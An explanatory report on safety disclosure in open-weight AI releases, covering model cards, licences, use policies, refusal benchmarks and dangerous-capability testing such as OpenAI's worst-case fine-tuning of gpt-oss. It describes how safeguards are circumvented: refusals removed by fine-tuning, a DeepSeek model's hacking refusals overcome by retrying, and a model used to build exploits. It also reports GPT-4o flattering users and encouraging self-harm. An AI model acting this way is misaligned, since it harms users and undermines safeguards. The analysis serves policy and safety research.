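# Safety documentation and evaluation disclosure in open-weight AI releases: China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere

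## Open-weight releases and the documents that come with them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, study it, alter it and share it. Developers usually publish a description of the model and a licence alongside the weights, and sometimes the results of safety tests. Developers have little control over a model after its release, so these documents provide much of what users, researchers and governments learn from the developer about the model's dangers. Their contents vary widely between companies and between countries.

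People often call these models "open source", but most are only partly open. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in software and science, open source means that outsiders get the code, the data and the methods. Most "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.ai, treats openness as a spectrum but counts the release of weights alone as an open release. For safety, that is the sensible place to draw the line, since the weights are what people need to repurpose a model.

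A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users send it requests through a website or an API (an interface for other programs). A closed, or proprietary, model is available only in this way, but an open-weight model can also be hosted. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published that day, noted that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model until the weights came out on 4 November. After that, it could only stop serving its own copy.

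### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to illustrate that developers cannot recall open weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and users now download it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have taken those copies back. Removing the files from Hugging Face would not withdraw the model either, because people who already have the weights can share them by other routes, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely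 Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A host can also fix a model for all its users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

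Developers also lose the ability to monitor how an open-weight model is used. A company that hosts a model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, but a developer can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's machines. Tse and colleagues add that the developer cannot trace a particular misuse back to its source.

Service-layer guardrails are filters and monitoring that run on a provider's servers and screen a model's inputs and outputs. They provide much of the protection in a hosted product. A developer can publish similar filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for a user to disable.

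That leaves the safety training inside the weights, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests. Others can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a comparatively small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch off safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals by accident. Refusals can also be overcome without retraining. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task and that testers got past this by trying again a few times. Developers have begun to use training methods meant to resist tampering, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their effectiveness against real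 attacks as uncertain, partly because nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

Closed models can also be misused. People trick them with cleverly worded requests ("jailbreaks"), and some providers let customers fine-tune them through an API, but the provider can respond when misuse occurs. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models need so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That seems right for fine-tuning, though only one person has to do it before others can copy the result. The argument is less convincing for running the models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5.

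Open weights are useful because of this same freedom from the developer's control. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own premises without sending data to anyone, and can build on a version that no provider will change or retire. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their own needs. Researchers need the weights to study a model's inner workings, and outsiders can check a developer's claims with the same tools that an attacker would use. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Open weights also spread the ability to build with AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. Reliable figures for their economic value are scarce, and Özcan and colleagues had to infer it from studies of open-source software and open science. The guide that Z.ai co-wrote contains a long list of benefits,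 which Z.ai has an interest in promoting because it releases open-weight models. But AISI, which has no models to sell, lists many of the same benefits and uses open weights in its own research.

### Who publishes weights

Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models, and American firms, European groups and a scattering of others publish their own.

| Place | Main developers, with their open-weight models |
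|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek (V and R series), Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Tencent (Hunyuan), MiniMax (M series) |
| United States | OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Nvidia (Nemotron), Amazon (Ergo), the non-profit Ai2 (OLMo) |
| Europe | Mistral AI in France (Mistral, Mixtral), a group of Swiss public institutions (Apertus) |
| Canada | Cohere (Command) |
| South Korea | LG AI Research (EXAONE), Upstage (Solar) |
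| The Gulf | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi (Falcon) |

Ai2 and the Swiss group publish training data and code too, so their models come close to open source in the strict sense. Most of the companies do not, and some, such as OpenAI and Google, sell access to stronger models than the ones they give away. Moonshot had a practical reason to publish its flagship, Kimi K3. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let other companies supply the computers.

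### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models in days. For each major open-weight release, he took the model's score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag grows until a better open model appears, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. The method excludes models that companies have built but not released, so the true distance between laboratories may be greater.

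The choice of index matters too. In October, Artificial Analysis, the firm whose data Raschka used, had placed the same Kimi model ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on another of its indexes. Older estimates disagree more sharply. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which also drew on Epoch AI's data from 2025, put it at about a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January. Together, these estimates suggest a gap of several months, but any more exact figure depends on the method.

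Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry and Lee, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading closed models had by then reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests, and the comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI's own tests, on slightly older models, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker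 evidence because it had fewer of them.

AISI regards the gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models get a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities but without the same safeguards. There is already evidence of what an attacker could do with a downloaded model. In a report of 29 October listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

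A short gap between open-weight models and the frontier also makes the developer's documentation more valuable. If an open-weight model arrived two years behind the frontier, outsiders would have had two years' experience with closed models of similar ability, and thin documentation would matter little. With a three-month gap, they have far less experience to draw on. The developer has had the model longest, may be the only one to have tested it before release, and cannot recall it if those tests missed something. Outsiders also need the test results to judge marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Closed developers' documentation of models of about the same strength is not a full substitute, because two models with equal overall scores can differ a good deal in biology or hacking, and a closed developer can rely on guardrails that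 a downloaded model does not have.

### The documents

The model card is the oldest of the documents in use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers and presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Errors in face recognition were among the failures the researchers had in mind. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, had discovered that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and others went on to show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Such faults had come to light only after people were using the systems.

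In the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, the developer fills in nine parts: model details, intended use, factors that might affect performance (such as a person's age or skin type), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended readers range from engineers choosing a model to policymakers and people affected by the model's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary methods.

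Model cards were designed for an honest user who might pick the wrong model, and for a model that might do its job badly for some group of people. None of a card's nine parts directly covers a model that does a harmful job well. The closest is the heading for out-of-scope uses, which "Model Cards for Model Reporting" compares to warning labels on food and toys. By 2024 NTIA was describing model cards as a place to also report the results of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but no one had redesigned the form for that purpose.

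Developers have come to write three other kinds of document besides the card. A system card is a longer report on a model as it works inside a product, including the safeguards around it. Customers, outside safety researchers and officials read it to judge whether the model and safeguards together are safe enough. A technical report is a paper for other researchers and engineers on how the developer built the model and how well it performs. It may cover safety at length or leave it out. A safety framework is a policy rather than a description of one model. It sets out which risks the developer will test for and what results would stop or restrict a release. It guides the company's staff, and outsiders can use it to hold the company to its commitments.

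A framework is of limited use to outsiders unless the developer also publishes an assessment of each model against it. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that Meta had released the weights of its latest models, the Llama 4 series, without publishing an assessment against its own framework.

The names of these documents are a poor guide to their contents. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is more than thirty pages long and, like a technical report, gives the number of layers in each model and the computing time used for training. It also covers jailbreaks and false statements, and reports results under OpenAI's safety framework, including tests on versions that the company had fine-tuned to be dangerous.

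OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card because a system card also describes the system around a model, which OpenAI would not control. It explained that many organisations would build the models into their own systems and make their own decisions about safety. It warned that some of them would need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. A chatbot built on gpt-oss therefore has no system card unless the company that built it writes one.

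## What model cards, licences and use policies contain

Nearly every popular open-weight model now has a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them. It also counted how many models named a licence and how many came with an acceptable use policy, which lists uses the developer forbids.

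| What came with the model | Models (of 500) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

By these figures, about three quarters of popular models (75.2%) come with some safety information, but only about a fifth (21.2%) come with rules about use. The first figure is too high, and the second depends heavily on how one treats a single company, Alibaba.

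### What counts as safety content

Chae and colleagues measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords. They took 12 risk categories from a guide to generative AI by NIST, the US standards agency, and listed keywords for each. A card counted towards a category if it contained at least one of that category's keywords. Information security had the most models, with 288, followed by CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers) with 256 and harmful bias with 183. The paper does not separately define "safety-specific fields", so the 75.2% seems to rest on the same search.

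Many of the keywords are ordinary words. The CBRN list includes anything that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities counts as discussing weapons of mass destruction. "Availability" counts towards information security, "environment" towards environmental impacts and "synthetic" towards obscene or abusive content. This probably explains why more cards appear to discuss CBRN dangers than bias, even though standard card templates include bias.

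The text of Mistral's card for Mistral Large 3, a model from December 2025, contains no safety test and no warning about harmful content. It describes the model's "capabilities" and advises users to define a clear "environment" for the model to work in. Those two words would place the card in three of the 12 categories: CBRN, information security and environmental impacts.

Safety keywords in a document don't show that anyone tested the model. They can appear in a stock warning that the model may show bias, or in a rule against using it to make chemical weapons. To show that someone tested the model for bias or asked it for help with a nerve agent, a card would have to describe the test, the conditions and the result. Chae and colleagues similarly complain that safety sections often rely on phrases such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer tested the model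 or what made its safeguards fail.

A search limited to model cards also undercounts safety disclosure, because some developers put their results in a long separate report, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The 75.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of cards that contain safety information. It does not reliably indicate how many developers have published such information elsewhere.

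*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and recorded, for each of 11 topics, whether the card covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. About 65% had something on safety evaluation, and about 60% on bias and on out-of-scope uses. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs.

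According to a caption in the Atlas, safety-critical topics are "often" below 50%, but of the figures in its text only interpretability falls that low. More informatively, the Atlas found that cards frequently mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but rarely described them in detail. A mention in 65% of cards is not far from the 75.2% that Chae and colleagues got from keywords, and the Atlas suggests that much of this material lacks detail.

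The 100 cards also used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and the licence under eight. Someone comparing two models therefore cannot rely on finding the same heading in both cards, and it is even harder to write a program that collects safety results from thousands of them.

Mamirov and colleagues then built a program to score the public documentation of 50 open and closed models. For each topic it searched the web, and three language models voted on whether the documents covered the topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. Scoring all 50 cost less than $3. Together, the models lost 148 of the 200 points available for documenting tests for deceptive behaviour, 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety. Large developers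 such as Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and Meta scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

These scores measure how complete a developer's documents are, so a detailed account of a weak test can earn as many points as a detailed account of a strong one. Red-teaming results are worth only one point in a hundred, the same as naming the organisation that built the model.

### Developers differ more than popular and obscure models

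Chae and colleagues also asked which models have fuller cards. They converted each card's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and used an algorithm to look for groups of similar cards. Several groups corresponded to developers. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

Part of this pattern must come from templates. A company that reuses the same installation instructions and headings will produce cards that look alike, whatever they contain about safety. The template also matters because whoever writes it decides whether the card has a place for safety results. The clusters suggest that company habit shapes a card more than user demand does.

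In every regression that Chae and colleagues ran, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² < 0.01). DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models, all widely used, were among both the thinly and the thickly documented, so a high download count does not mean that a model has a thorough card.

That result applies only within the top 500, where every model is popular. Documentation is far scarcer across Hugging Face as a whole. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) examined 456,545 ready-to-use models in June 2024. Developers had documented an evaluation for 15.9% of them and risks for 2.2%. The methods and dates differ, but keywords alone cannot explain a gap as wide as that between 2.2% and 75.2%. Popular models as a group are probably better documented than little-used ones, even if popularity makes no visible difference within the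 top 500.

Chakraborti and colleagues also found that, among 7,902 models with enough information and genuinely open licences, developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to document risks. Among 789 of those models that had entered Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models, however, the higher scorers were less likely to document risks. Leaderboards rank models on accuracy, so developers get no credit there for listing faults. Documenting risks also takes effort, and respondents in an internal Hugging Face study that Chakraborti and colleagues cite found the risk section the longest and hardest part of a model card to complete.

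Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, or use another model to grade its answers. The new model can pick up the older one's habits, including what it refuses and how. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these influences in any standard form. This is another gap in model cards, and it matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Without that disclosure, a company that builds on the new model cannot tell whether the model's refusals come from deliberate safety training or from imitation, and has little basis for predicting when they will fail.

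### Why permissive licences clash with use policies

A model card describes a model but does not restrict its use. Developers who want to forbid certain uses have to write a use policy, and whether that policy is binding depends largely on the accompanying licence.

Of the 500 models, 307 (61.4%) had a permissive licence, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under the MIT licence. Both licences were written for software and give anyone permanent, free permission to use, change, share and sell the work, provided they keep the notices when they pass it on. Both deliberately omit a list of forbidden uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that ban use in particular fields, such as weapons or advertising.

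Suppose a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a policy on its website that forbids using the model for cyberattacks. The licence permits anyone to use the model, with no exception for cyberattacks. It also lists all the conditions for redistributing the model, and following the policy is not one of them. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy.

If the developer argues that the use policy is a separate agreement, it must show that the user agreed to it, or at least had proper notice. An open-source licence can work without the user's consent because it rests on copyright, and a person who rejects the licence has no right to copy the work. A use policy doesn't have that backing. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, and in 2014 a federal appeals court refused to do so in a case against the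 bookseller Barnes & Noble. Someone who downloads weights from Hugging Face may never visit the developer's site.

When someone republishes a model, the developer's licence usually stays with the weights because it requires people to pass it on. For example, Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a converted copy of Mistral's newest model, lists Mistral's licence at the top of its page. A policy on the developer's website has no such requirement, so it is more likely to be left out when others republish the model.

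The obvious remedy is to put the forbidden uses into the licence itself, and 89 of the 500 models had such a licence. Meta's licence for Llama is the best known. BigScience, an international research project, did the same with its BLOOM model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as an example of a release with weights, data and code but restrictions on use. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of AI licences, treats such licences as a separate category. Traditional licences mostly regulate how people distribute a work, whereas these regulate how people use it, which is much harder to check.

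Licence restrictions often have nothing to do with safety. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that licences such as Llama's and Gemma's can also impose rules on naming and branding, and often require separate permission for very large deployments. A count of "restricted" models therefore doesn't distinguish rules against harm from rules that protect the developer's business.

Even a well-drafted licence may be weak because it rests on copyright. Copyright requires a human author, but training sets a model's weights automatically, and no court has settled whether copyright covers them. If it does not, people need no permission to copy the weights, and the developer has to rely on contract law, which raises the problem of whether users consented to the terms. It is also unclear whether a model trained on another model's outputs derives from that model and inherits its restrictions.

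The developer of a downloaded model also usually never learns when someone breaches its use policy. Chae and colleagues still think policies are worth having because they can set shared expectations and give platforms such as Hugging Face grounds for removing a model. They propose a standard safety card and a version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached. That could well influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to lose, but a licence is unlikely to deter criminals who are already breaking hacking laws.

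### Qwen, Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek

The developers of four of the most widely used model families each handled this problem differently, but all forbade harm to others, illegal use and deception. The table shows their arrangements as Chae and colleagues described them in January 2026.

| Model family | Licence | Where the use rules are | Further grounds listed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0, sometimes MIT | Alibaba's website; neither card nor licence refers to them | High-risk uses, platform abuse, protection of minors | Warnings, removal and similar steps |
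| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's community licence | In the licence | Failure to disclose, interaction with third-party tools | Termination of the licence |
| Gemma (Google) | Google's own terms | A separate policy that the cards refer to | Sexually explicit content | Restriction of use |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own agreement; MIT plus the base model's terms for distilled models | An attachment to the agreement | Military use, personal data, automated uses, discrimination, exploitation | Restriction of use |

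Qwen is the clearest case of conflict between a licence and a use policy. Alibaba gives people nearly unlimited rights under Apache 2.0, then restricts what they may do in a policy that the model card does not mention. The policy's penalties make sense for a hosted service, where Alibaba can warn a customer or remove content, but not for a copy on someone else's computer.

Chae and colleagues reasonably left Qwen's use policy out of their count because a person reading the model card would not learn of it. Qwen accounted for 96 models, or 19.2% of the sample, and counting them would have raised the share with a use policy from 21.2% to 40.4%. Alibaba could produce the same increase by adding a link to the policy to its model cards.

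Meta's arrangement is the most legally coherent of the four because its use policy is part of the licence, and a user who breaks the policy loses the right to use the model. Google kept its policy in a separate document but tied it to Gemma's terms and referred to it in the model cards, so users had notice. But Google can restrict the use of a downloaded copy only through legal means.

DeepSeek's own agreement was, on paper, at least as strict as Meta's or Google's, so Chinese terms are not always laxer than American ones. DeepSeek's distilled models, which it made by training other developers' smaller models on the outputs of its own, had different terms. Chae and colleagues report that these models came under both the MIT licence and the licence of the original base model. If the base model is a Llama, the user has a permissive licence from DeepSeek and a restrictive one from Meta for the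 same weights.

### Mistral and other developers outside China and the United States

Mistral has long been open about leaving safety to its users. Its 2025 documentation page *Model weights* describes the open models it lists as "not tuned for safety", so that users can set their own moderation. It also describes Apache 2.0 as permitting use "without any constraints". Anyone deploying one of these models learns that they must add protections themselves, which is more useful than a stock warning, but the page does not describe how the models behave without those protections.

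The card for Mistral Large 3 lists three limitations, all concerning performance or convenience: the model is not a specialised reasoning model, it can trail specialised models on images, and it is difficult to run. The licence section names Apache 2.0 and adds a sentence forbidding any use that violates other people's rights. This is a smaller version of the Qwen problem, although Mistral's card at least shows the licence and the added restriction together.

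Mistral also offers a zip file of documentation for Large 3 on a separate legal site, so the company may have run safety tests even though the card reports no results. People who download the weights see the card, but they would have to know about the legal site to look there.

Mistral disclosed more about its next flagship, Mistral Large 4, which it opened as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026, three weeks before it planned to publish the weights. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company set aside the interval for testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. Mistral announced that red-teamers would get the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This access is closer to what an attacker would have after the release than access through the ordinary hosted service.

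Mistral released the weights on 29 October and reported in the accompanying announcement that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three public test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). Mistral also tested other models and measured refusal rates of 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 51% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The announcement names the test sets, so others can attempt the same comparison. However, the 96.6% figure covers only cyber requests and applies to the model as released, before anyone has fine-tuned it to stop refusing.

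Mistral also published strong results on hacking skills. The preview solved 93% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a test based on security competitions. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on another test that involves reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Mistral says several leading closed models scored near zero on this second test because they refused the task, and it presents its own model's compliance as an advantage for defenders.

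Attackers and defenders both need to reproduce flaws, though defenders do it to fix them, and a refusal in the middle of an attack could harm them. Mistral compared the scores with its competitors' scores, while another developer might have reported them as evidence of a dangerous capability and compared them with a limit set in advance. Readers can use the scores to judge the risk, but they have to decide for themselves what level is too dangerous.

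Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral warned the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, something the company had observed since the preview. Mistral planned to strengthen the safeguards over the following months, but that would do little to stop an attacker who already had the October weights. The detailed technical report was still to come when Cornelißen wrote, a day after the release.

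For Large 4, Mistral replaced Apache 2.0 with its own adaptation of the MIT licence. The new licence requires companies that sell access to hosted models to get a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Most other businesses can use, change and share the model freely. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 includes a restriction with a similar purpose, but it applies only to companies in groups with revenue of at least $20 million. Cornelißen mentions no ban on harmful uses in Mistral's licence. A custom licence would have been a natural place for one, but the restriction Mistral added protects its hosting business.

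Outside bodies have examined some other Mistral models. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested an older model in French, together with a filter on its outputs. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* gives the combination an overall safety rating of "Very Good", but that rating does not apply to the weights run without the filter. *Ministral 3 3B*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, assesses Mistral's public summary of a small model's training data. It gives the summary a C for transparency (57.93%), partly because Mistral listed neither the websites it had crawled nor all the large public datasets it had used.

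The table below shows the safety evidence for Mistral's two latest flagship models. "Not found" means the item did not appear in the documents read. "Not examined" is not evidence of what a developer has or has not published.

| Model and documents | Harm benchmark | Red-teaming | Dangerous-capability result | Refusal figures | Outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 (model card) | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
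| Mistral Large 4 (announcements of 6 and 29 October 2026) | Yes, cyber prompts only | Announced; results not found | Cyber scores, presented as strengths | 96.6% of malicious cyber requests | Yes, of cyber skills (Artificial Analysis) |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Command (Cohere, Canada) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
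| EXAONE (LG, South Korea) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Falcon (Abu Dhabi) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

The survey by Chae and colleagues covers the Cohere and Falcon licences. Cohere's terms are stricter than those of Mistral Large 3 or 4 because Cohere adds an acceptable use addendum to a Creative Commons licence that already prohibits commercial use. The survey classes the Falcon 2 licence, which one model in the sample used, as permissive.

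## Developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer tests whether a model could give real help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and compares the result with a limit. Mistral published Large 4's hacking scores but did not say what score would have been too dangerous. An evaluation has six steps, and outsiders can check its conclusion only if the developer documents each of them.

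| Step | What the developer does | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Describes the attacker, the attacker's resources and the harm | The assumed skill and budget, and whether the attacker can retrain the model |
| Tasks | Chooses tests that stand in for parts of the harm | What the tasks involve, how many there are and whether the answers were online |
| Elicitation | Tries to get the model's best performance | The tools, the number of attempts and how often the model refused |
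| Comparison | Gives the same tasks to people or other models | Who the people were, and whether the other models had equal help |
| Threshold | Sets the result that would be too dangerous | The figure and the reason for it |
| Decision | Releases the model, changes it or holds it back | Who decided, and on which results |

The threat model shapes every later step of testing. A November 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compares the safety tests of eight companies. It lists two sets of biology tests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One covers help for people with little expertise, and the other covers whether the model could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale research. A model could show no ability on the second set and still be dangerous in a novice's hands. Developers of open-weight models also have to consider attackers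 who retrain the model.

Developers can't test a model by having it help with a real attack, so they use stand-ins, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure or breaking into a simulated network. Low scores on these tasks are more informative than high ones. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on its gpt-oss tests, makes this point about simulated networks. A model that does badly on them probably lacks skills that an automated attack would need, but one that does well may still be unable to carry out a real attack.

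A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the developer tried hard to get a high one. As released, gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, it stopped refusing and beat the human experts' score. Anyone relying on the first result would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't answer the questions, and refusals are the easiest part of a model for a downloader to remove.

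Developers also need to give figures when they report results against a threshold. Google sets an early-warning level below each of its main limits. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks without reaching the limit itself. Google could truthfully have reported only that the model was below the limit, but readers would not have learned how close it was.

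### How OpenAI set up the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss, from August 2025, describe the fullest early example of this kind of testing for an open-weight model. In July, the company had postponed the release to do more of this testing. Its Preparedness Framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it could give novices meaningful extra help creating a known biological threat.

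OpenAI first tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as users would download it. The model stayed below the company's indicative thresholds for High in all three categories. Earlier open-weight developers had often looked only at the released version. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's first Gemma paper and Meta's Llama 3 paper, both from 2024, as estimating harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. (That undersells Meta, which had also tested whether Llama 3 helped volunteers with simulated attacks.)

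OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models as a group.

For the first question, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong engineers, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. Such an attacker matters even though the High threshold in biology concerns novices, because a skilled group can do the training and post the result for novices to download.

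OpenAI did the worst-case fine-tuning in two parts, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. OpenAI then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using web searches and specialist questions, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using practice challenges. It did not release either version.

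OpenAI did not fine-tune a version for AI research, so the worst-case claim covers two of the framework's three categories. Wallace and colleagues considered gpt-oss far from High in the AI research category and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that. In the tests of the released models, OpenAI's closed models o3 and o4-mini still performed best.

### Biology

The tests ranged from answering factual questions to repairing failed experiments. In the table below, an 80th-percentile expert is one who scored higher than about 80% of the experts tested.

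| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Fine-tuned gpt-oss above the baseline |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% (average) | All models above |
| Obscure or hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th-percentile expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | All models above the first figure, none above the second |
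| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures, 108 questions | 42% (median expert); 54% (consensus) | All models below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures, 52 procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | All models below |

The models were strong on factual knowledge but worse than experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. OpenAI's conclusion that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High depends heavily on that weakness. OpenAI had good reason to treat troubleshooting as a bottleneck, because a novice following a complicated procedure will make mistakes and need to find them.

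OpenAI's choice of baseline is harder to defend, because the High threshold concerns help to novices but the company compared the model with scientists who had PhDs and laboratory experience. A model could be worse than an experienced virologist at finding errors and still be far better than the novice it is helping. A more direct test would give novices a harmless laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups' results. OpenAI's documents include no such test for gpt-oss.

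For ProtocolQA, the model card describes 54% as the experts' "consensus" score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th-percentile expert's score. These are different measures, and the two documents don't make clear which one OpenAI used. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result here, because every model also scored below the median expert's 42%, but it would matter for a model scoring around 50%.

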